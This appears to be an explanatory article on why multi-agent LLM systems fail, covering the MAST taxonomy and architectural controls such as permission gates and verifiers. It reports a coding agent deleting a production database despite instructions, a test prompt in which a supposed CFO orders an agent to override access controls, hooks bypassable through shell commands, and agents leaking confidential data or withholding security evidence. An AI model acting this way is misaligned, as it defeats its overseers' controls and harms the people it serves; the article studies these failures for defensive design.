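# Architectural controls against specification, coordination and verification failures in multi-agent LLM systems

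## What a multi-agent system is and what counts as a control

AI engineers now use the term "multi-agent system" for a group of programs built on large language models (LLMs) that work together on one task. Each program, called an agent, runs a language model in a loop with instructions, a record of what has happened so far, and tools it can use to act. Developers build these systems for jobs that a single agent handles badly, such as researching in several directions at once or changing a very large codebase.

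In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted them into three broad categories, which amount to bad specification, coordination and verification. Engineers have responded by changing the structure of the systems, chiefly through role boundaries, typed interfaces, single-writer state, verifier steps and approval gates. People call all of these "controls", but they also use the word for a firmly worded sentence in a prompt, which doesn't change the system's structure.

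### Agents, tool calls and traces

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes the loop an agent follows. A user sets a task, and the model forms a plan, acts through its tools, looks at the results and adjusts. It repeats this until the task is done or it reaches a stopping condition, such as a pause for human review. The main difference from an ordinary automation script is that nobody writes out the steps beforehand.

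The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example to read a file or send a payment. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. Many systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling tools. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between the model's decision and the real event, such as between a request to delete a file and the deletion itself. It calls this boundary the only place where enforcement is possible.

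A handoff is any point at which one agent passes work or information to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for cases where control of the conversation passes to a specialist agent. It uses "agents as tools" for cases where a manager calls the specialist and stays responsible for the reply. The broader sense is more useful for studying failures because information can be lost in both cases.

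Shared state is data that more than one agent can read and at least one can change, such as a database, a folder of files or a common to-do list. A trace is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and result. The traces that Cemri and colleagues collected average more than 15,000 lines each, which makes it harder to rely on a person to check them.

### An invented software team

A hypothetical small online shop illustrates these terms. It uses four agents: a planner, two coders and a reviewer. The owner asks for discount codes at the checkout. The planner assigns the price calculation to Coder A and the checkout page to Coder B, and the reviewer reads the coders' work. All four agents can change the code repository, where the program's files are kept, and can call a deployment tool that puts the repository's current contents on the live website. Each agent's prompt includes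 an instruction not to deploy until the reviewer has approved.

The repository is shared state, the planner's assignments are handoffs, and a request to deploy is a tool call. Here is how the team could fail in each of the three ways:

- Specification: neither the owner nor the planner settles whether a customer may combine two codes, and the coders build a checkout that gives goods away.
- Coordination: Coder B saves an old copy of the pricing file over the one Coder A has just corrected, and the correction disappears.
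- Verification: the reviewer reads the change, never runs it, and approves a checkout that charges a negative price when a code is worth more than the order.

No agent in these stories is malicious, and each might be quite good at its own job.

### How work flows between agents

The shop's team has a planner in charge, which is one common arrangement. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five arrangements, and Anthropic's guide to building agents adds the fixed sequence, or pipeline. Four basic arrangements cover most cases.

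| Arrangement | How work flows |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subagents | One agent or program divides the task, assigns the parts, and combines the results that come back. |
| Pipeline | Each agent finishes its stage and passes the output to the next in a fixed order. |
| Peers with a message board | Agents post events by topic, and a router delivers each event to the agents that subscribe to that topic. |
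| Shared workspace | Agents read and write one common store and act on whatever they find there. |

Real systems mix these arrangements. The invented team has an orchestrator for assignments and a shared workspace for code, and Anthropic reports that such hybrids are common in production. Cemri and colleagues describe the systems they studied as assembly lines, hierarchies and stars (one agent in the middle, the rest around it), which fit the first two rows of the table reasonably well.

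The arrangement largely determines where failures occur. An orchestrator can become an information bottleneck. If a subagent that checks security finds a flaw that affects another subagent's work, the orchestrator has to identify the connection and pass it on, and Anthropic observes that details are often lost in summaries after a few such handoffs. In a pipeline, an early mistake becomes part of the next stage's input. A router on a message board can misclassify or drop an event, which then goes unhandled without causing a crash. A shared workspace removes the intermediary, but agents can duplicate work, make conflicting edits, or keep responding to each other's responses, spending money without making progress.

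Anthropic counts a generator paired with a verifier as a distinct arrangement. The generator produces a draft, and the verifier accepts it or returns it with comments. This repeats until the verifier accepts a draft or the agents reach a limit on the number of rounds. The shop's coders and reviewer form such a pair within the larger team.

### Controls and instructions

The shop already has a rule that deployment must wait for the reviewer, but the rule is only a sentence in a prompt. Suppose the owner changes the deployment tool so that it refuses any version of the code without a recorded approval, and makes sure the agents have no other route to the website. The wording of the rule stays the same, but the tool now enforces it, whereas before it depended on the agents following the prompt.

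An architectural control is a constraint or check built into the system that holds whatever the model writes, whereas a prompt instruction depends on the model obeying it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the limit would still hold if the agent produced the worst possible text through error, confusion or manipulation.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) turns this into a three-phase procedure. The model first proposes an action from a finite list 𝒜. A checker that contains no language model then applies a fixed rule σ(a, params, ctx) to the action, its parameters and its context (who is asking, in which session, with what permissions), and returns either "allow" or "deny". A trusted program executes the action only if the checker returns "allow". The paper proves that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside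 𝒜 or that σ denies, provided the checker is deterministic, sits outside the model and checks every action. The proof follows almost directly from these conditions, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting them. The result concerns only authorization, so the model can still propose harmful actions, and any that are in 𝒜 and allowed by σ will be executed.

An instruction is useful for guiding an agent towards sensible plans, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) points to a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo calls relying on such instructions for protection "Pretty Please" enforcement, and argues that a well-established access control should have been used instead.

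A single incident does not show how often such failures occur. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often models selected a forbidden tool when given the same tasks under an instruction and under a control. The experiment used a registry of 507 tools and 200 tasks written so that a forbidden tool looked like the natural choice. In one task, an agent limited to analytics receives a message from a supposed chief financial officer, who demands an urgent refund and tells it to override the access controls.

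| Model | No guidance | Prompt lists the permitted tools and forbids the rest | Program removes forbidden tools from view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The last column is true by construction, since a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list. (The program also checks each call again when it arrives, in case a model names a tool it was never shown.) The middle column is the real finding, but Uppala tried only one prompt template. Two of the models are small and the third dates from 2025, so a stronger model might do better. The setup also forced every model to call a tool, which ruled out declining, the obvious right answer. A follow-up let the models decline and gave them requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the prompt restricting them, Claude Haiku 4.5 called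 no tool 99% of the time and Llama 13% of the time. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the difference between models, which means a developer who swaps one model for another may change how well a prompt rule holds without changing the rule.

Commercial tools make the same distinction. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions affect what Claude tries to do but not what the program allows.

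Real controls tend to fall short of the proviso that they stand in the way of every action. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows users how to attach a script, called a hook, that runs before every file edit and blocks changes to protected files, but warns that Claude can still change those files with shell commands, which bypass the hook. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code checks its permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while a separate sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits shell commands and anything they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. Each control covers only the actions that pass through it, so in the shop, a deployment tool that requires approval does not stop a coder that has the web server's password from bypassing the tool.

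### When a model does the judging

Verifiers blur the line between fixed rules and requests. A reviewer step is part of the structure if it always runs and its rejection always blocks deployment, but the judgement inside the step may come from a language model and so be unreliable.

Whether a step runs and is binding regardless of what the agents write is a separate question from who or what reaches the verdict. In Claude Code, for example, the program runs a hook at a set point every time, but Anthropic also offers hooks that put the question to a Claude model when a decision calls for judgement. A model can also be involved earlier. In Conseca, a system Baracaldo discusses, a language model writes the policy on the fly and a deterministic program enforces it.

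The claim that a control "holds whatever the model writes" must therefore specify which model. In the repaired shop, the approval requirement fully constrains the planner and the coders. It does not constrain the reviewer in the same way, because the reviewer's own text grants approval. A misleading code comment can defeat the control by persuading the reviewer to approve the code, even though the approval requirement is still enforced.

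Designers cannot keep models out of every check. Baracaldo separates strict policies, such as a list of forbidden words, from fuzzy ones, such as "prevent hateful speech", and accepts that a fuzzy policy may have no deterministic enforcement. The mistake is to rely on a model to follow a rule that a hard mechanism could have enforced. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) makes a similar division for security, with a deterministic monitor limiting the permitted actions and people reviewing what no rule can decide, such as the content of a report. A program can check whether a version of the code has an approval on file, but a person or a model must judge, at least in part, whether the discount feature does what the owner wanted.

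A judging model also needs criteria to judge against. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check that the output is good will rubber-stamp it. The structure guarantees that the check takes place, but not that it is done well. A verifier step therefore counts as a control over the order of events, while its verdict is only evidence about the quality of the work.

### Preventing, detecting and recovering

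Controls also differ in when they act. Some prevent failures, some detect them, and some limit or undo the damage. Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that reliability is mainly a property of architecture, and that much of it means containing failures, since no design will eliminate them.

Its running example is an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of vehicles. When an overheating alert comes in, the agent suggests a cause and a response. Preventive controls apply before the system acts on the vehicle. Most tools can only read data or run simulations, the few that can act are reversible and capped, and a program checks every argument. Detection relies on monitors that compare planned with actual behaviour, and on structured logs that let engineers replay the episode afterwards. If any check fails, the system halts safely, sends no command to the vehicle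 and calls a person. Other forms of recovery include checkpoints from which an agent can restart and compensating actions, which are new steps that offset an earlier one that cannot be reversed.

For the shop, taking the deployment tool away from the coders is prevention, an alarm on negative prices is detection, and restoring yesterday's version of the website is recovery. The reviewer is harder to classify because it detects defects in the code but prevents harm to customers only if deployment waits for its verdict. Under the original prompt-only rule, the reviewer could find the pricing bug a minute after Coder B had shipped it.

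Recovery tends to be the least satisfying of the three, because restoring software is easier than reversing its effects. Restoring the old checkout takes seconds, but the orders that went out at a negative price need refunds, cancellations and emails to customers, and a customer who has already received the goods may not want to return them.

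## How failures are classified

In the discount-code example, the invented shop had one failure in each broad category, and each failure had an obvious cause. Failures in real traces are rarely so clear, and a label like "bad coordination" covers too many different mistakes for an engineer to know what to repair. Cemri and colleagues therefore divided their three categories into 14 narrower failure modes, which they named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Several later research teams have used or disputed it.

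### The 14 modes of MAST

Other papers often cite the modes by number. Each percentage below is one mode's share of all the failures Cemri and colleagues counted in the later version of their paper, which covers 1,642 traces.

| Category | Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task. | 11.8% |
| Specification | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role, for example by doing another agent's job. | 1.5% |
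| Specification | 1.3 Step repetition | The agents redo steps they have already finished. | 15.7% |
| Specification | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and carries on from an earlier point. | 2.8% |
| Specification | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise that they should stop. | 12.4% |
| Coordination | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again without good reason and loses its progress. | 2.2% |
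| Coordination | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and acts without asking. | 6.8% |
| Coordination | 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective. | 7.4% |
| Coordination | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent knows something the others need and doesn't pass it on. | 0.9% |
| Coordination | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent receives information or advice and disregards it. | 1.9% |
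| Coordination | 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another. | 13.2% |
| Verification | 3.1 Premature termination | The agents stop before they have met the objective or exchanged what they needed to. | 6.2% |
| Verification | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check skips part of it. | 8.2% |
| Verification | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but fails to catch what is wrong. | 9.1% |

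Four modes (step repetition, reasoning–action mismatch, missed stopping conditions and disobeying the task) make up just over half of the total, and an agent working alone could commit any of them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora et al., 2026) applied MAST to single agents that had to find the causes of IT outages in a benchmark. The agents followed the ReAct pattern, in which one model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. They abandoned plans, repeated tool calls and made syntax errors. A tally of MAST modes is therefore a poor measure of the harm caused by using several agents.

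Some of the classification also depends on judgment. Agents that run too long are classed as specification failures and agents that stop too soon as verification failures, but an engineer might reasonably treat both as one problem with the stopping rule.

### Building the taxonomy and testing agreement

Cemri and colleagues built their failure categories from traces instead of starting with a list. Six expert annotators read more than 150 traces and wrote a short description of each failure, a method called open coding. They compared new descriptions with earlier ones, grouped similar failures together, and continued until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure.

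A taxonomy isn't much use if two people who read the same trace give it different labels. The annotators therefore labelled the same traces separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement luck alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the fraction of decisions on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the fraction on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people each find a rare mode in 10 of 100 traces, they would agree on about 82 traces by chance, nearly always because both said "absent". If they actually agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, well below the raw agreement of 0.94.

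In the first round, on five traces, agreement between the annotators was only 0.24. They discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and tried again on new traces. Agreement rose to 0.92 in the second round and was 0.84 in the third, again on five traces each. The NeurIPS version of the paper reports 0.88, the average of those last two rounds.

Checking five traces for 14 modes takes only 70 yes-or-no decisions. If the annotators marked about a fifth of them "present", a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to roughly 17 disagreements, 0.92 to two and 0.84 to four. The improvement on the first round is too big to be luck, but 0.92 and 0.84 are practically the same. Both scores also come from annotators who had debated and refined the definitions together, and a newcomer with only the written definitions would probably do worse.

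*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how the meaning of MAST's labels can change when other papers use them. The paper maps the mistakes of forecasting agents onto MAST's failure modes. In one case, agents working by consensus anchored on a midpoint, which fitted no mode cleanly. The paper chooses 2.4 as the nearest mode and describes it as agents arriving at different interpretations of the same target, but 2.4 in MAST is information withholding.

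Labelling 1,642 long traces by hand was impractical, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77 when the prompt included the definitions and some worked examples, and 0.58 without the examples. A kappa of 0.77 is respectable, but the shares in the table still reflect labelling errors as well as agent failures.

A different labelling model might make different mistakes. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, gave three additional judge models the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions, and the judges could still disagree about what had gone wrong. Their task was harder than that of MAST's labeller because they saw only each run's final response, not its trace. Even so, comparisons of failures between two systems should use the same labeller for both.

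### What the shares measure

The April 2025 version of the MAST paper attributed 41.8% of failures to specification, 36.9% to coordination and 21.3% to verification, compared with 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% in the later version. Coordination's share fell mainly because one mode, failing to ask for clarification, dropped from 11.7% to 6.8%. The drop is weak evidence that agents became better at asking questions, because the set of traces also changed between versions.

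The first figure means that 44% of the failures counted were specification failures, not that 44% of runs failed because of bad specifications. Suppose the shop's team has two failures in 100 jobs, one of specification and one of verification, and a rival's team has 80 in 100, split evenly. Specification failures make up 50% of the total for both teams. If the rival then eliminates every verification failure, its specification share rises to 100%, even though its team fails half as often.

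The shares also depend on the seven frameworks and the tasks that Cemri and colleagues chose. For instance, a framework with no verifier can't have failures caused by a verifier's wrong verdict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models make different mistakes, or at least make the same ones less often.

A labelled failure does not always make a run fail. Agents that repeat a finished step, the most frequent failure mode in MAST, may waste money and time and still reach the right answer. The shares support only the modest claim that none of the three categories was negligible in the systems Cemri and colleagues studied.

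### Cases on the border

Suppose the shop's owner states plainly that customers may not combine two discount codes, but Coder A writes code that allows it. MAST classifies this failure as mode 1.1, in the specification category, even though nothing was wrong with the specification.

Cemri and colleagues count disobedience as a specification failure because they expect a well-designed system to carry out a short, clear request. When it doesn't, in their view, the way its designers divided the roles and the work may be as much to blame as the model. The NeurIPS version renames the category "system design issues", which suits its contents better. For deciding what to repair, it is more useful to limit specification failures to those that begin in how somebody set out the task, the roles or the stopping conditions. Coder A's disobedience doesn't fit that definition, and rewriting the instruction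 would do little good. The two "disobey" modes make up 13.3 of the category's 44.2 percentage points, so MAST's total probably overstates how many failures a better brief could prevent. It is hard to say by how much, since some of the disobeyed instructions may have been vague.

In the negative-price example, Coder B wrote the bug and the reviewer approved the code without running it. Cemri and colleagues classify a failure by its origin, which avoids counting every failure in a system with a verifier as a verification failure. If the task required prices to be zero or higher, Coder B broke that requirement and the bug counts as 1.1. If the task didn't specify a minimum price and Coder B guessed, the better label is 2.2, failing to ask. A trace can carry several labels, so the reviewer's skipped test is also labeled 3.2.

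The coordination modes are hard to tell apart from the output alone. For example, Coder A might start storing prices in pence instead of pounds, so that the checkout page shows £2,000 for a £20 shirt. If Coder A never mentioned the change, the failure is information withholding. If Coder B noticed the odd numbers and guessed what they meant, it is a failure to ask for clarification. If Coder A did explain the change and Coder B carried on in pounds, Coder B ignored another agent's input. The customer sees the same price in all three cases, so classifying the failure requires the trace.

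### Failures to recover

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind classifying failures by their origin, which is that the origin matters most. The study examined debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. The questions came from eight datasets in areas such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that ran for more than one round.

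Unlike in open coding, the researchers fixed six broad families of error in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models then summarised each failed debate, proposed narrower labels and grouped them, with some human pruning. A taxonomy made this way might reflect the habits of the models that made it, so the team had three people annotate each of 200 failed debates and describe what went wrong before seeing any of the categories. The narrow labels covered 93.4% of the errors these people named. This is a better test of whether a taxonomy leaves things out than MAST's kappa, which measures only how consistently people apply the existing labels.

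A labelling model that didn't know the outcomes found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 comparison debates that ended in the right answer. The percentages below are the share of debates that contained each kind of error, adjusted for the mix of datasets.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
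| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common whether the group ended up right or wrong. The groups that went wrong were those that settled on an answer too early or didn't use a correction they received. The timing fits this account. Individual mistakes cluster in the first round, trouble with consensus grows in the second, once the agents have seen each other's answers, and failed recoveries accumulate later.

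MAST has no mode for failing to recover from a mistake. The closest modes are ignoring another agent's input and the verification modes, but none quite describes a group in which one agent has the right answer and the others persuade it to abandon that answer. If Pitre and colleagues are right, counting failures by where they originate could lead an engineer to work on preventing mistakes that successful teams make just as often.

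Some of the gap follows from the definitions, however, because a debate that contains a mistake and ends in a wrong answer has almost necessarily failed to recover. Premature consensus, which appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, is better evidence because a group can agree too early and still be right. The agents also ran on open-weight models, some of them very small, and debate is an unusually simple kind of teamwork, since every agent has the same job and none of them builds or deploys anything. A bad deployment in the shop takes effect at once, so there may be no later round in which to recover.

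These labels also depend on context. When a group drifts from one answer to another, Pitre and colleagues call it a consensus failure if the drift made the agreement unstable, and a recovery failure if it moved the group away from a correction it already had. Careful readers could easily disagree about which label fits, and the researchers allow themselves to give one debate several labels.

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, had already listed this kind of group pressure as a risk in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Its six failure modes are:

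- cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's erratic errors spread through the rest
- communication failures between agents
- monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models fail in the same way at the same moment
- conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of questioning them
- deficient theory of mind, in which agents misjudge what the others know or intend
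- mixed-motive dynamics, in which agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a bad result together

The list comes from risk analysis, not from counting traces, so it doesn't show how common each mode is. It is useful because several of its modes are properties of the whole group. Monoculture collapse, for example, is hard to express in MAST because all the agents may have the same blind spot even though each one follows its instructions, shares what it knows and checks the others' work.

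### Agents that work for different people

Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common goal. If the shop's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, they may not share a goal, and some of the definitions that assume one no longer apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent served its own principal (the person or organisation it acts for). The 488 scenarios ranged from legal teams with shared goals to buyers and sellers with different ones. Each agent had its own files, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by sending messages.

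The team automatically tagged events in the traces, developed categories by open coding, and checked the important tags against logs of what each agent had done. They needed the logs because when an agent says it has no access to a document, the conversation alone can't establish whether the statement is true, mistaken or a lie. They identified 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verification, and conduct.

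Shekkizhar and colleagues compared each of their failure modes with those in MAST. Five take much the same form in both settings. Six have a counterpart in MAST but become more acute when the agents are separate, and two change their meaning. The remaining seven have no counterpart. The team omits three MAST modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) because it regards them as failures of a shared process that these agents don't have.

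The two failure modes that change meaning differ most from MAST. In MAST, withholding information is always a failure, but in one of the new scenarios the failure was sharing it. A software vendor's agent and a client's agent settled a dispute over poor service. Both filed the same $24,000 credit, and the outcome passed all ten checks. But the vendor's agent had told the client what the vendor's confidential review found about the cause of one incident, which its instructions forbade.

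Following instructions can also count as a failure. In another scenario, a security agent blocked a software release because it could not rule out that the release contained a malicious package. The release agent had private instructions to ship, so it withheld the evidence and shipped. The closest failure mode in MAST is disobeying the task specification, but the release agent did exactly what it was told. Whether an act counts as a failure depends on whose interests the judge considers and on the rules both sides were supposed to follow, which a taxonomy for a single team does not need to address.

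The claim that seven modes have no counterpart is less convincing. One of the seven is "confident false missing", in which an agent declares a document unavailable when another agent has it. In a legal task, an agent reported that nobody had supplied some zoning rules. The only other agent had them, and the first had never asked. The memo still scored 0.91 out of 1. The failure looks very much like MAST's failure to ask for clarification, and since the two agents were on the same side, it could surely happen in an ordinary team whose members keep separate files. The new label does specify something that MAST's definition leaves vague, which is that the agent went on to state a falsehood in its final report.

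No agent in any of the traces verified another agent's factual claim against a source, although some agents did redo calculations. These were 2026 systems built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the age of the models doesn't explain this. Shekkizhar and colleagues say that their results show which failures occur, not how often, and that the automatic tagging may have missed some.

### Faults that developers report

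All of these taxonomies, apart from Gradient Institute's, are based on traces of what agents did. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) instead studied what developers had to fix. They collected 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects that build agents or agent-building tools, then read a sample of 385 by hand to identify each fault, its symptoms and its root cause.

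Shah and colleagues arrange their 34 fault types by component because, they argue, MAST doesn't connect failures to the parts of the system that produce them. An engineer who finds "task derailment" in a trace still has to find out whether the model, the memory, a tool or the program that joins them caused it. The two most common root causes resemble ordinary software problems. Mismatched data formats account for 28.0%, for example when a model's output doesn't have the structure that the next program expects, and changes in outside software that the project depends on account for another 21.9%.

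These findings differ greatly from MAST's but don't really contradict them. Developers report a bug when something visibly breaks, and Shah and colleagues kept only closed reports and merged changes. An agent that quietly misreads its task may lead to no report, or to one that nobody can reproduce. Traces have the opposite bias, since an annotator sees the strange behaviour but may never learn that an expired password caused it. In the shop, "the agent ignored the reviewer's comments" and "the comments arrived in a format the program couldn't read" might describe the same failure.

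The sample is also weighted towards frameworks for building agents, which account for 234 of the 385 faults, while finished applications account for only 37. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. The others' suggested refinements included better coverage of coordination between agents, for which MAST has six modes.

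## Whether the failures come from the design, the model or the number of agents

When Coder B in the invented shop ships a checkout that charges negative prices, the owner can respond in three ways. The owner can change the team's structure, for example by making the deployment tool block any code that hasn't passed a pricing test. The owner can also pay for a better model, which might never write the bug, or drop three of the four agents and give the whole job to the remaining one.

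The case for architectural controls is a case for the first response. Cemri and colleagues made the best-known version of it, which has three steps:

1. A multi-agent system does better when its design changes and its model stays the same.
2. The design was therefore causing failures.
3. Better models alone will therefore not remove those failures.

They add an analogy with human organisations, where capable people still cause disasters if the organisation is badly structured. The third step, which they offered as a conjecture in 2025, has held up least well.

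Some later papers draw the same conclusion directly from the taxonomy, without arguing for it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the base model, and Ishfaq and Melo (2026) interpret the same data similarly in *ToMAS*. The 79% is the sum of the first two categories in the April 2025 version of MAST. Those categories describe what went wrong, not what would have prevented it, and a better model might avoid some of the failures in both. Determining the cause requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

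### Redesigns that keep the model fixed

Cemri and colleagues redesigned two systems. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer and reviewer. They tested it on writing 32 programs, such as a two-player chess game and a body-mass calculator. Their first change was to rewrite the role prompts so that only senior agents could end a conversation, because the agent playing the chief product officer had been closing discussions before they covered all the constraints. They also prompted the tester to look for edge cases. Their second change was to the order of work. The original ChatDev went through its phases once, whereas the new version kept returning to the code until the chief technology officer confirmed that the code satisfied every review, or until the process reached a maximum number of rounds.

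The other system, built with the AG2 framework, worked on 200 school-level maths problems from the GSM-Plus dataset. It paired a student agent with an assistant that could run Python. The first change made the prompt more orderly and added a section on checking the answer. The second replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation.

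| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, short coding exercises (HumanEval) | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Rewritten prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The ChatDev percentages in the first column represent 8, 11 and 13 working programs. A gain of five programs is encouraging, but it is small enough that it might be due to chance. The review loop also gives the model more attempts at each program, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than better organisation. A fairer baseline would be the original ChatDev with several tries at each task.

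The AG2 results fit the argument less well. With GPT-4, a better prompt gained five points, while new roles gained less than one, which Cemri and colleagues could not distinguish from noise (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes gained between four and five points. Because the new roles helped with GPT-4o but showed no clear gain with the closely related GPT-4, it's hard to say whether the improvement came from the design or the model.

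In this experiment, "design" covers both prompts and structure, but a rewritten prompt is an instruction, not a control. Half of the evidence that design matters is therefore evidence for writing better prompts. Only the review loop and the rule that only the verifier can end the conversation are structural changes that could support the case for controls.

All of these results come from models in use in 2024. A current model could probably write a chess game for the terminal unaided, so the figures are a poor guide to what a review loop would add today.

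In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) found much larger effects with the model held fixed. They studied adaptive systems, in which an algorithm chooses the agents' roles and connections by trying them on sample tasks. Every agent ran on the same open-weight model, GPT-oss-20B. A team tuned on legal questions answered 63.5% of new legal questions correctly. A team tuned on yes-or-no questions answered 0.6% of those legal questions correctly, largely because its agents couldn't produce the kind of answer a multiple-choice question requires. One replied "True" when asked to choose among several options.

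They also swapped a design's roles and message routes separately. Roles learned on other subjects lowered a team's score by 9 to 19 percentage points. Message routes learned on other subjects lowered it by at most 5 points, and in one case the score rose. A designer with limited time should probably look at the roles first.

This is good evidence for the first step, but it shows only that a bad design can ruin a capable model, not that a good design can make up for a poor model. The study by So and colleagues also found that a team can keep its score after its teamwork has broken down. The legal team scored 41.8% on university science problems, slightly above the 38.9% of the team tuned on science, even though its agents barely kept to their roles. For example, an agent called the Legal Text Extractor attempted physics calculations.

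So and colleagues call this "illusory coordination" and attribute the correct answers to the strength of the individual models. They measured how well agents kept to their roles by comparing each agent's output with its role description and with the other agents' outputs. This measure had almost no correlation with accuracy. Text similarity is a crude test of teamwork, so it may have missed something useful that the agents were doing. Even so, a correct final answer is poor evidence that the arrangement of agents produced it.

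### Varying only the coordination scheme

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a further problem with comparing designs, taken from earlier work by Ao and colleagues. Two architectures usually differ in more than their organisation. If one has more documents, more tool calls or longer transcripts, it may score higher because it has more information, not because its agents work together better.

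The paper's experiment therefore varied only the coordination scheme. Every scheme used the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, prompt template and limit on reply length. The agents estimated the probability of a "yes" on 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the questions resolved after the model's training data ended, and the agents had no web search.

The experiment used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

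| Scheme | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of researcher, analyst and forecaster | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

Betting prices on the site scored 0.152, so no scheme beat the market. None of the ten pairwise comparisons between schemes was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.075). A less strict analysis did find revision until agreement worse than three of the other schemes, and the paper estimates that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm this. The orchestrator and the independent forecasters scored almost the same, though the orchestrator cost three times as much.

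The experiment didn't hold total computation equal, on the grounds that a pipeline inherently uses more than three short independent forecasts. This makes the small differences more striking, because even the schemes that used more computation gained very little accuracy. But agents forecasting without a search engine have little to coordinate. They share no files and hand over no half-finished work, so a null result here is almost no evidence about a team that edits one code repository. The schemes differed much more on questions about economics (0.120 to 0.241) than on sports (0.166 to 0.178), which may mean that coordination matters more for some subjects, although each subject had only about 17 questions.

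### A failure can have two causes

Even if the first step is sound and a redesign does remove some failures, the second step is true only in a limited sense. Running Coder B on a model that doesn't write the bug would have prevented the negative price in the shop, and so would a deployment tool that requires a pricing test. In that sense, the weak model and the missing test both caused the failure.

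An experiment that changes only the design can't show whether failures come from the design, the model or the number of agents. Another experiment could keep the design fixed, use a better model and also find fewer failures. Someone could then blame the model with equal justification, and the two results wouldn't contradict each other. Cemri and colleagues are careful to say that failures are "not solely" due to the model, which follows from their results. It doesn't follow that better models will be insufficient, because they never tried a much better model.

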